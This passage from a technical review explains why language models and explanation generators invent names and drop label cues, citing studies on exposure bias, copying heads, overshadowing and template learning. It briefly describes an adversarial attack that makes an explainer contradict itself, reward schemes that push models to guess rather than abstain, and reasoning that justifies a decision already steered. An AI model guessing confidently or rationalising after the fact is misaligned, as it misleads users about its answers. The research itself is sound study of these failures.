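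The table gives the share of hallucinations outside the medical domain. The beam size is the number of partial translations the system keeps at each step while searching for the most probable translation. Label smoothing is a training technique that reserves some probability for words other than the correct one.

| Training | Beam size 1 | Beam size 4 | Beam size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 35% | 37% |
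| Standard, then MRT | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Standard with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Standard with label smoothing, then MRT | 24% | 26% | 32% |

MRT reduced hallucinations in every column, but by about a fifth at most, so most hallucinations must have another cause or be ones MRT cannot fix. Some of the reduction may also come from MRT optimising a score for the whole sentence, rather than from its change to the preceding words.

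Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the standard model gave to correct translations of non-medical sentences and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations were clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the words of both had similar probabilities, so a hallucination that got past the beginning would be at little disadvantage. A wider beam keeps more bad beginnings as candidates, which is consistent with the rising percentages in the table. For medical sentences, the correct beginning had a much larger advantage.

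MRT would need a different loss to prevent invented names in explanations, because BLEU barely penalises a single wrong noun.

### How much of each word comes from the input

If exposure bias makes a decoder rely too heavily on its own words, the source should contribute less to each prediction. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this in English-to-French systems with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the score of the predicted word, treats it as a total of 1, and divides it backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share on to the units that fed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. A unit with a share of 0.5 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 0.375 and 0.125. The total stays the same, so at the input

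share from the source + share from the preceding target words = 1

Voita and colleagues found that the source's share declines as a translation gets longer. The decline is harmless in itself, because a longer prefix leaves less uncertainty about which source words to use. But when they replaced the beginning of the translation with the fluent beginning of an unrelated sentence, the model made little use of the source. The source's share dropped sharply at every later position, even after a single wrong word.

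The MRT model retained the highest source share after these random beginnings. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the source share. Voita and colleagues concluded that exposure bias makes models more prone to over-rely on the preceding words. The comparison supports this, although there is no absolute threshold for too much reliance. The model used the source more after beginnings it had generated itself than after human-written ones. The problem therefore arose when the beginning was unrelated to the source, not whenever the model continued its own text.

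An E-HANS explanation that starts with "the psychologists" falls in between, since its grammar fits the premise but its noun doesn't. Models trained on more sentence pairs also relied more on the source, which suggests that the few-shot generator was especially likely to underuse its input. But relying heavily on the source doesn't guarantee the right name, since a decoder can attend closely to "singer" and still write "musician".

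### When exposure bias matters

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, worked out how quickly errors can accumulate. They treat text generation as imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Let ε be the average error per word when all the preceding words are correct, and T the number of words. The total error R (unrelated to the R in Kawata and colleagues' formula) then satisfies

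Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies if mistakes have no effect on later words. The upper limit applies in the worst case, where the error per word grows steadily along the text. Arora and colleagues gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles and let it continue each to a total of up to 512 tokens. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. The model made 61% more errors than it would have without accumulation when it always chose the most probable next word, and 25% more with one form of random sampling.

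Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, did not reveal this. It correlated almost perfectly with the error per word after correct text (0.9997), but much less with the error per word in text the model had generated (0.40). A generator can therefore have a low validation loss and still make serious errors when it writes on its own.

Under the bound, the worst case is smaller for explanations because they are short. In E-HANS they average 13.3 tokens, so the worst case is about 13 times the best one, compared with 512 times for a text of 512 tokens. Lower excess error also does not necessarily mean less invention. Sampling reduced excess error in GPT-2, but Ji and colleagues cite evidence that sampling for more diverse text is associated with more hallucination.

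The clearest counter-evidence comes from video captioning. In *Thinking Hallucination for Video Captioning*, Ullah and Mohanta (2022) scored captions for objects and actions that were not in the video, giving more weight to those whose meanings were further from the real ones. For example, "A man is riding a horse" scores 8.12 if he is actually on a motorcycle. They compared ordinary teacher forcing with two methods designed to reduce exposure bias. Scheduled sampling sometimes gives the model its own words during training, and professor forcing trains it to behave similarly whether it receives its own words or the correct ones.

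| Training method | Hallucination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 7.02 |
| Scheduled sampling | 7.01 |
| Professor forcing | 6.98 |

These differences are negligible. Two other changes had already lowered the score from 10.57 to 7.02: training the visual features to predict the objects and actions in the captions, and adding gates that control how much the decoder uses each kind of visual feature and the preceding word. Better information from the input and a better balance between input and text helped far more than the methods for reducing exposure bias.

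The captioning and translation results are consistent. Ullah and Mohanta trained and tested on the same kind of video, and Wang and Sennrich likewise found few hallucinations in the domain they had trained on. In familiar conditions a model rarely makes a first error, so it is rarely misled by its own output. Unseen nouns in E-HANS are a shift in vocabulary, so exposure bias probably adds some errors there, but only after the unfamiliar noun has caused the first one.

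Larger models' own mistakes can also lead them to make more. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured errors in an image-description model's responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the model's error after correct text and after its own text widened with length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models doing long series of simple steps make more errors when their earlier errors are visible. Removing older steps from the context helped, but asking the models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect occurs regardless of model size but disappears when a model reasons before answering. These tasks involve many steps, so the effect on a one-sentence explanation is probably much smaller.

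### When the training explanations go beyond the input

A generator may also invent things because the target texts it was trained on contain information that isn't in their inputs. Ji and colleagues give the example of WikiBio, a dataset for generating biographies from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles. The target text is the first sentence of the article, and 62% of these sentences contain information that isn't in the box. A model can't learn to derive a birthplace from a box that doesn't include one, but it still lowers its loss by writing a common birthplace.

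Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what models learn from answers they cannot work out. They propose that a model learns a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest average loss over all such examples, and that it falls back on this guess for unfamiliar questions at test time.

Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. In one version, the correct answers to questions unfamiliar to the model were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, its predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. In a quiz task, they replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't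 know" answers on random questions, familiarity made no difference, so the effect depended on which questions had that answer.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When the reward was 2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, the model guessed. A random choice among four answers gets 0.25 · 2 − 0.75 · 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining. When abstaining had a reward of 0, the model abstained instead.

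These experiments concern facts that a model hasn't learned, whereas an explanation generator receives the relevant sentences as input. Their findings also apply to any part of a training explanation that the input doesn't determine. When an e-SNLI annotator mentions hands because someone is holding a stick, the generator can learn the connection, since people generally hold sticks in their hands. If an annotator adds a detail that neither the sentences nor common knowledge support, the generator can only learn how often such details occur. The loss doesn't distinguish between these additions, so the generator learns to supply arbitrary details as well as useful background.

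Training on unsupported material can't explain the invented people in E-HANS, however, because the published examples of its true explanations name only people from the sentence pair. Ji and colleagues also report that hallucination persists in datasets whose targets hardly depart from the source. Pretraining on e-SNLI, whose explanations do contain outside material, reduced the inventions. For this generator, the benefit of a wider vocabulary evidently outweighed any tendency to add outside material that it learned from the annotators' explanations.

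## How large language models copy names from a text, and when they fail to

The generator that Zhou and Tan trained had apparently never learned to copy nouns from its input. Current large language models usually copy names from short prompts correctly. When they fail, information from the relevant part of the text has often reached the right place in the network, but something else has had more influence on the output.

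### Moving a name through the network

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token in the text. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads to this vector, then adds the output of a feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention moves information between positions. At position i, a head gives each position j up to that point a weight a_ij, and the weights add up to 1. The head then outputs

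Σ_j a_ij · x_j W

where x_j is the vector at position j and W is a matrix learned in training. The weights determine where the head reads, and W determines what it passes on. In a copying head, W preserves the identity of the token, so reading from "singer" raises the score of "singer" as the next word. A feed-forward network works on one position at a time. It resembles a lookup table in which patterns in the vector activate other, stored vectors, and researchers think that it holds much of what a model has memorised in training.

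To copy a name, the model has to select the earlier mention, move its content to the output position, and give it a higher score than any competing word from the model's memory. Suppose that "singer" and "musician" start with equal scores, copying heads add 4 to "singer", and feed-forward networks add 3 to "musician". Ignoring all other words, the probability of "singer" is e^4 / (e^4 + e^3), or 73%. If the copying heads add only 2, the probability falls to 27%, even though the heads still read from the right word.

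### Late layers and the words around the name

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which layers copy names in Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers. The researchers put 100 names, nearly all famous, into five short prompts. One prompt states that Einstein is the speaker's friend and asks for the friend's name.

In one experiment, the output position had access to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model produced the right person only when the window was in the second half of its layers, and the best windows almost always succeeded. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end, with a weaker stretch around layer 24. Blocking access to the name in windows of eight layers impaired copying most in the same two groups. The first experiment left out names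 that the model already got wrong when the surrounding words had no access to them, so its success rates apply only to the easier cases.

The model relied heavily on the surrounding words to copy the name. When He and colleagues blocked those words from attending to the name, the output position could still attend to it directly, but almost half of the answers were another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompts, many answers were simply wrong. When asked which of apple, mouse, Nobel and flute was a person's name, the model answered "Mouse". In those two prompts, the late layers attended much less to the name. Restoring that attention brought back some form of the right name almost every time. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, also corrected many answers.

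The surrounding words seem to direct attention to the name without storing it. When the output position could read only those words, nearly all answers were wrong. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" corrected some answers, but adding "a human" or the wrong profession didn't help.

These results suggest that a model can pass on who or what a word refers to without passing on the word itself. That would fit the E-HANS generator, which wrote "musician" for "singer", though that generator was a much smaller model with a different design. The comparison is also limited because the experiment tested only famous names, and a model can produce "George" from "Orwell" only if it has stored the full name.

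### Lost context and injected memories

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes two mechanisms as causally validated: copying heads that fail to retain the context, and feed-forward networks that overwrite it with facts from training. The paper uses them to explain why even an irrelevant text can stop a model from giving an answer it has memorised. However, the study it cites for this investigated the opposite problem, in which a model gives a memorised answer despite a relevant text, and that study's causal evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

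In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) examined Llama2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked the hallucinations in model responses to supplied documents. They gave each attention head a context score by comparing the document tokens it attended to most with the token the model was generating. They also measured how much each feed-forward network changed the predicted probabilities of the next token.

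Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones, and the difference tended to be larger for copying heads. Late feed-forward networks changed the prediction more in hallucinated responses. GPT-4o judged that attention was on the relevant part of the document in 77.5% of the hallucinations. The information was therefore usually lost after the model had attended to the right passage, although a head can attend to the right passage and still miss the right word.

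The feed-forward measure is harder to interpret because it records any change in the prediction, including changes unrelated to stored facts. Sun and colleagues call their two scores proxies.

Their causal test randomised the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. Each change lowered the probability of truthful responses more than the same change to nearby components did. Truthful responses therefore depend on these components, but the test doesn't show that the components caused the real hallucinations. A more direct test strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks whenever the scores predicted a hallucination. This reduced hallucinations somewhat, as rated by GPT-4o. For the model in these tests, the best detector built from the scores ranks a hallucinated response above a truthful one about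 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the two causes probably don't explain all hallucinations.

### Answers that are in the prompt but not in the output

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in a simpler task. A prompt assigns "apple" to KEY1 and, after some filler text, "banana" to KEY2. After more filler, the model has to give the value of KEY1. The filler contained many decoys, and there were about 50 possible answers. They call a wrong answer a procedural hallucination, because the prompt determines the right one and the model needs no outside knowledge.

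When each stretch of filler was 256 tokens long, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 10.7% of the time and Gemma-2-2B did so 99.5% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly 38.5% of the time with stretches of 2,048 tokens. In 65% of Qwen's errors and 98% of Llama's, the model gave one of the other possible answers, so it responded to the question but chose the wrong value.

Karim and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, on trials where Qwen had chosen a wrong value. From the last layer's vector, it recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. From a middle layer it managed only 8.3%. The right answer had therefore reached the output position late in the network without winning. They express this as a ratio,

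η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

where V is the right answer, Y the model's choice, H its internal vector, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A ratio well below 1 means that the vector contains information about the answer that the choice doesn't reflect.

To find where the right answer was lost, the researchers transplanted internal activity from successful runs into failed ones. In all three model families, late attention layers restored the right answer and late feed-forward networks corrupted it. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues found using different models and a different method.

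Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. No results are reported for repetitions with irrelevant or wrong content, so some of that gain may come from having the answer close to the question in a convenient format. Distance hardly matters for a one-sentence premise but could matter for explanations of long documents.

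### How strong the signal from the text must be

If the right name is present but the model favors another, a stronger signal from the text should sometimes make the model choose the right one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*. Out-of-context hallucination is their term for claims that the supplied evidence doesn't support. They isolated the evidence's contribution by restricting the sum in the attention formula to positions j within the evidence.

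For facts the models had originally stated correctly, removing this contribution lowered the share of correct facts from 100% to between 10.0% and 16.7%. Another test used hallucinations from RAGTruth and let the models continue from just before the false fact, which rules out exposure bias from that fact. The models stated the supported fact about 62% of the time with the contribution and 8–14% of the time without it.

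A model that can't read the evidence will naturally miss most of the facts in it. Removal therefore shows that the facts travel through attention, but not that a weak signal caused the hallucinations. For that, the better test is to strengthen the signal where a model goes wrong. Chen and colleagues measured the outcome by the margin

m = log p(supported token) − log p(strongest other token)

which is positive when the supported token wins. For the RAGTruth errors, the margin was about −5.4, so the winning token was about 220 times as probable as the supported one. Adding the evidence's contribution once improved the margin by 1.12, which reduced that ratio by a factor of about three. This was rarely enough. The table shows how often the supported token won when they multiplied the added contribution by different weights, and when they added a random vector of equal size instead.

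| Weight | Evidence contribution | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 32.5% | 2.5% |

The advantage over random vectors shows that the evidence's signal carried the right fact even where the model had hallucinated. But strengthening that signal never corrected more than about a third of the errors, so most of them must involve something that a stronger signal can't fix.

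In Qwen, halving the contribution reduced the median margin for correct choices from 8.23 to 5.63, and removing three quarters of it reduced the margin to −0.57. A model may therefore lose much of the signal before it suddenly writes a different fact. The contribution had its largest effect in the middle-to-late layers, roughly where He and colleagues found name copying.

### Names as keys to memory

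In NLI, a model may also label a pair "entailment" because the hypothesis is a fact it memorized, even when the premise doesn't support it. McKenna, Li and colleagues demonstrated this with LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023).

They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they kept the names in the premise but replaced the relation between them with a random one. For example, they paired the new premise "George Bush resided in Texas" with the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. In a manual check, only 9.6% of the new premises entailed their hypotheses. GPT-3.5 nevertheless answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the pairs whose hypotheses it had labelled true, and for 18.8% of the others. This answer was therefore 2.2 times as likely when GPT-3.5 had labelled the hypothesis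 true, compared with 1.9 times for LLaMA and 2.0 times for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely changed its results.

McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names in the original pairs, which left the correct labels unchanged. The table gives GPT-3.5's precision and recall for the answer "entailment".

| Names in the pair | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4% | 92.3% |
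| Placeholders such as "location X" | 65.1% | 75.7% |
| Rare real names | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| Common real names | 68.8% | 55.3% |

They concluded that names work as indices to memorised statements. GPT-3.5 may instead have been less likely to endorse the new sentences because they sounded implausible, as in "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". That would still be an effect of memory, but of general knowledge about Helsinki rather than of a memorised sentence.

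The experiments measured labels, not explanations. But if a predict-then-explain system takes its label from memory in this way, it must then justify an entailment that the premise doesn't support, which it can do only by adding to the premise or misreading it.

Newer models usually follow a text that contradicts their memory. Jeripity Venkata tested five of them on 450 factual questions, each paired with a sentence naming a wrong answer. In one condition, the model saw the sentence with the question. In another, it saw the sentence after answering the question. For 100 of the questions, he told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the text might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. The first two columns cover only the best-known facts, where memory should be strongest.

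| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When he told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document almost every time. Asking a model to explain an NLI label from the premise is closest to that condition, so these models should rarely replace a name in a short premise with one from memory.

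A model could do very well on Jeripity Venkata's test and still show the bias that McKenna and colleagues found. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the text supplies an answer and the model only has to repeat it. In McKenna and colleagues' test, the hypothesis is true but the premise doesn't support it, so the model has to withhold a familiar conclusion.

### Giving the explainer selected knowledge

One remedy is to control what the explanation generator receives. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) presents RExC, a system that first selects the most important words of the input. It passes them to a separate model that generates background knowledge, and then selects the relevant pieces. For an input about men in a bicycle race, the selected knowledge might be that men are people and that a bicycle race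 requires bikes. The generator writes the explanation from this knowledge and the input, and a final component predicts the label from the explanation and the input.

Human raters gave a clear "yes" to 93.9% of RExC's explanations on e-SNLI, compared with 82.7% of WT5's and 94.1% of those written by people. RExC's label accuracy was 92.9%, slightly above WT5's 92.1%. Most of the improvement in the explanations depended on selecting words from the input. The share of "yes" ratings fell to 83.2% without that step, but only to 91.7% without the selection of knowledge.

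Majumder and colleagues gave the generator better material, but it can still write any noun in its vocabulary. The knowledge model is also a generator and always returns something, so it can introduce false statements too. e-SNLI's test pairs resemble its training pairs, so these results don't show whether the method would prevent invented names when the vocabulary is unfamiliar.

### Training a model to copy

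In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed that models whose RAGTruth answers copied more from the documents also hallucinated less. They then prompted models to build answers mostly from phrases in the supplied text, filtered and ranked the results, and trained on pairs of better and worse answers to make the better ones more probable.

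With 365 training samples, the method beat the best alternative by 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points on FaithEval, a test in which the supplied text contradicts common knowledge. Llama-3-8B, for example, reached 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for a method trained on 18,000 samples. The gain may not come entirely from copying, because where the correct answer was available, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the best high-copying response and added wrong answers to the others. According to their analysis, the training left the model's representation of the context largely unchanged and mainly changed how much the model relied on memory. A model trained this way will also more readily repeat false claims from a document.

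They measure copying by two scores:

coverage = Σ|f| / |A|

density = Σ|f|² / |A|

|A| is the length of the answer and |f| is the length of each copied fragment. The E-HANS explanation "the chaplains near the singer are still the chaplains" has nine words and copies fragments of five and two words from its premise. Its coverage is 7/9, or 0.78, and its density is 29/9, or 3.2. Replacing both mentions of "chaplains" with "psychologists" lowers coverage to 0.56 and density to 1.2. Unlike BLEU, these scores therefore respond strongly to an invented name.

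Measures such as coverage don't detect a false relation between names that occur in the input. The reversed clause "the strategists offended the musician" has a coverage of 1 because every word occurs in the premise. Omitting the label cue can even raise coverage, since label cues usually consist of words that the input lacks. In "the programmers existed if the psychologists ran, we do not know whether the psychologists ...", 10 of the 15 words belong to copied fragments, so coverage is 0.67. Deleting everything after the comma, including the label cue, raises it to 1.

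## Why the words that decide the label go missing

To copy a name, a generator has to find the right word in its input. It usually can't copy a label cue such as "we do not know" because the cue isn't in the input. As Kumar and Talukdar argue, the generator has to infer the label before it can choose the right wording, so an explain-then-predict generator is also a classifier.

### Choosing a template means choosing a label

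In E-HANS, a premise with "if" needs an explanation with "we do not know", while the same premise with "though" needs one that starts with "though suggests". A generator that has learned a set of templates T gives an explanation e the probability

p(e | x) = Σ p(T | x) · p(e | T, x)

where the sum runs over the templates. The factor p(e | T, x) covers filling the gaps with the right nouns. The factor p(T | x) covers the choice of template, and because "we do not know" occurs only in explanations for non-entailment, that choice requires a judgment about the label. A generator can therefore copy every noun correctly and still write the wrong explanation.

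Kumar and Talukdar provide evidence that these judgments are a major source of error. They rebuilt the explain-first system of Camburu and colleagues with newer models, using GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa as the classifier. Its label accuracy on SNLI was 86.2%. Classifiers that read human explanations get about 97% of labels right, so most of the errors must have arisen in the generator. A RoBERTa classifier that read the sentence pair directly reached 91.5%. The gap was much wider on MNLI, which neither system had trained on, where the explain-first system scored 56.1% and the direct classifier scored 79.3%.

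If cue errors are classification errors, they should increase most when the sentence pattern is unfamiliar, whereas invented names should increase most when the words are unfamiliar. Zhou and Tan's results roughly fit this prediction. Unseen templates lowered recall for "we do not know" more than unseen words did, while most invented names at k = 16 came from unseen words. Their precision figure conflicts with their examples, but this matters less here because extra cues and missing cues are both classification errors.

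The evidence is still indirect. An unseen sentence template may need an explanation template the generator has never produced, so the generator could fail even if it had inferred the label correctly. Unseen words also caused wrong template choices, as in the chaplain example, although the label doesn't depend on anyone's profession. A better test would check whether an ordinary classifier makes mistakes on the same pairs, but Zhou and Tan report no such comparison.

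### How early the label is settled

The generator doesn't have to determine the label before it writes the first word. In "the programmers existed if the psychologists ran, we do not know", seven words come before the cue "we do not know", and restating the condition first could help the generator get the cue right.

Research on larger models suggests that the timing depends on the task. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict from a reasoning model's internal vectors whether the model would call an external tool. The probe sometimes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the vectors towards the opposite decision changed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the new decision.

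School mathematics gives the opposite result. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the researchers stopped Qwen 2.5 models after their first reasoning step and asked for the answer. At that point, the models could answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

Probes can also be misleading. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe that averages the vectors preceding "yes" answers, subtracts the average for "no" answers, and compares new vectors with the difference. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before a model names an option may detect only the option the model is about to name. On one benchmark, the final answer was clearly readable before the model had named any option, but this doesn't establish when the model committed to it.

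Choosing an NLI label is closer to making a yes-or-no decision than to doing a calculation with many steps, so it is plausible that a large model often chooses the label before it starts the explanation. However, none of these experiments tested NLI explanations.

### How little the loss rewards the cue

The following estimate comes from the loss formula, not from a published measurement. Suppose a generator has learned everything about an explanation except whether it needs the cue. Once it has written the cue's first token (in the example above, the comma before "we"), the rest of the cue is almost entirely predictable, so nearly all the uncertainty falls on one token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.5, the loss there is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. E-HANS explanations average 13.3 tokens, so this adds only 0.69 / 13.3 = 0.05 to the loss per token.

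Camburu and colleagues' best generator had a perplexity of 6.1 on e-SNLI, or a loss of ln 6.1 = 1.81 per token. Guessing the cue at random would account for about 3% of a loss of that size.

Greedy decoding turns this small difference in loss into a large difference in output. It always takes the most probable token, so it leaves out the cue whenever an alternative is even slightly more probable. The table assumes that the only alternative to the cue is a full stop.

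| Probability of the cue's first token | Loss at that token | Added loss per token | Does greedy decoding write the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.07 | no |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.17 | no |

When the probability of the cue falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the loss per token changes by only 0.03, but greedy decoding goes from always including the cue to never including it. If the generator gave the cue a probability of 0.4 for every non-entailment pair, random sampling would still include it in 40% of the explanations.

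Searching for the most probable complete sentence can leave out the cue even when greedy decoding includes it, because every extra token lowers the total probability. Suppose the comma that leads to the cue has a probability of 0.52, and the full stop has 0.48. Greedy decoding picks the comma and goes on to write the cue. But if each of the nine tokens after the comma has a probability of 0.98, the longer sentence has a total probability of 0.52 · 0.98⁹ = 0.43. This is below 0.48, so a perfect search would choose the sentence without the cue.

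The generator may still learn the cue even if the cue contributes only a small share of the loss. The gradient at a token depends on that token's own probability, so training corrects an uncertain cue as strongly as an equally uncertain noun. In E-HANS, where the rest of a familiar explanation is almost entirely predictable, the cue could even make up most of the remaining loss. The small share matters more when researchers choose between saved versions of a generator by their average loss. Raising the probability of every other token from 0.90 to 0.95 would lower that average by about as much as guessing the cue at random would raise it.

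Models that write a label and an explanation as one string have a similar problem with the label itself. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues, 2023) reports that e-SNLI labels average 2.0 tokens and explanations 16.8. The researchers gave label tokens a weight of 0.8 and explanation tokens 0.2, which raises the label's share of the total weight from 11% to 32%. This doesn't help the cue, because it counts as part of the explanation.

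### Templates in human explanations

The annotators of e-SNLI chose their own words, but they often used templates too. Typical ones are "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction. Camburu and colleagues found that 11% of the explanations did little more than insert the premise and hypothesis into a template, and had workers rewrite them. Template explanations with more useful content stayed in the dataset.

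Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, listed the most common templates for each label, about ten per label according to *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023). Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, state that a published list covers 97.4% of the explanations in the training set. In the 2019 experiments, however, 2.6% of the test set had explanations that neither matched a template nor contained a negation. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, so the 97.4% may instead refer to explanations that a model generated for the test set, and may include some that contained "not" but matched no template.

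The same few phrases recur with different contents in a generator's training data, so they are easy to learn. The generator can also learn a phrase separately from the content that should justify it. For example, changing the template of "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" but keeping its content produces "Eat implies sleep", which is an explanation for entailment.

*Make Up Your Mind!* used such changes to make an explain-first model contradict itself. The researchers negated an explanation or moved its content into another label's template. A second model then proposed a new hypothesis that might lead the first to produce the altered explanation. For a premise about a snowboarder, the first model explained one hypothesis with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside".

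The attack found 540 distinct contradictory pairs of explanations from 9,824 test examples. In a hand-checked sample, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which leaves about 443 pairs. The true number is probably higher, because the search counted a contradiction only if the model reproduced an altered explanation word for word. In the snowboarding example, the two explanations differ only in the word that signals the label.

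### When a frequent condition hides a rare one

Even a model that has learned the right templates may choose the wrong one because it ignores the word that determines the label. This resembles knowledge overshadowing, a term from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A prompt contains two conditions, A and B, and the model answers almost as if B were absent:

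p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered Kim Jong Un, who fits the country but not the profession. Another model, asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, answered Albert Einstein.

The researchers fine-tuned five models on invented facts in which one condition was 10 to 100 times as common as another. They measured how often a model gave the common condition's answer to questions with the rare condition, divided by how often it gave that answer to questions with the common condition, where it was correct. When the rare condition was a "not", this ratio rose from 72.7% to 83.0% for Llama-2-7B as the imbalance grew from 10:1 to 100:1. It was lower for questions about time, location and gender.

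In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on synthetic data and fitted three formulas to the rate R:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

P is the relative popularity, the number of training examples with the common condition divided by the number with the rare one. L is the relative length, the number of tokens in the shared text and the distinguishing words combined, divided by the number in the distinguishing words. S is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six tokens are shared, so L is 7. Under each formula, every doubling of the variable adds the same amount to R. If raising P from 10 to 20 adds five percentage points, raising it from 20 to 40 adds five more. This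 can't continue indefinitely, since R is close to its maximum of 100%.

The formulas also predicted the rates of models fine-tuned on natural language tasks, with an average relative error of 8.0%, or four percentage points when the actual rate is 50%.

The evidence that model size matters is less consistent. In the 2024 experiments on synthetic data, the average rates for the Pythia family were 77.3% at 160 million parameters, 78.4% at 1.4 billion and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. At an imbalance of 100:1, however, the smallest Pythia model had a higher rate than the largest. The larger models with the highest rates came from other families, so size may not explain their rates.

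Current models still make similar mistakes. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled one of them out, and asked the models to choose between them. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

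Models also make errors on everyday questions. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 such questions, Gemini made errors on 3.6% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. The researchers built these questions as traps, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary prompts. They also offer a proof that a model can choose the candidate with the more frequent association, but it assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates. The proof therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the evidence, but not why or how often it does.

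### Finding the neglected word and amplifying it

One test for overshadowing, based on its definition, is to delete a token from the prompt and compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after. If they hardly change, that token may have been overshadowed. The test needs further criteria, because deleting an irrelevant word also changes little. In the 2024 experiments, its F1 score for predicting hallucinations, which combines precision and recall, ranged from about 42% to 84% across models and tasks.

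Once the test has identified a neglected word, contrastive decoding gives it more influence. Let X be the full prompt and X′ the prompt without that word. For tokens that are plausible with both prompts, the new score is

score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

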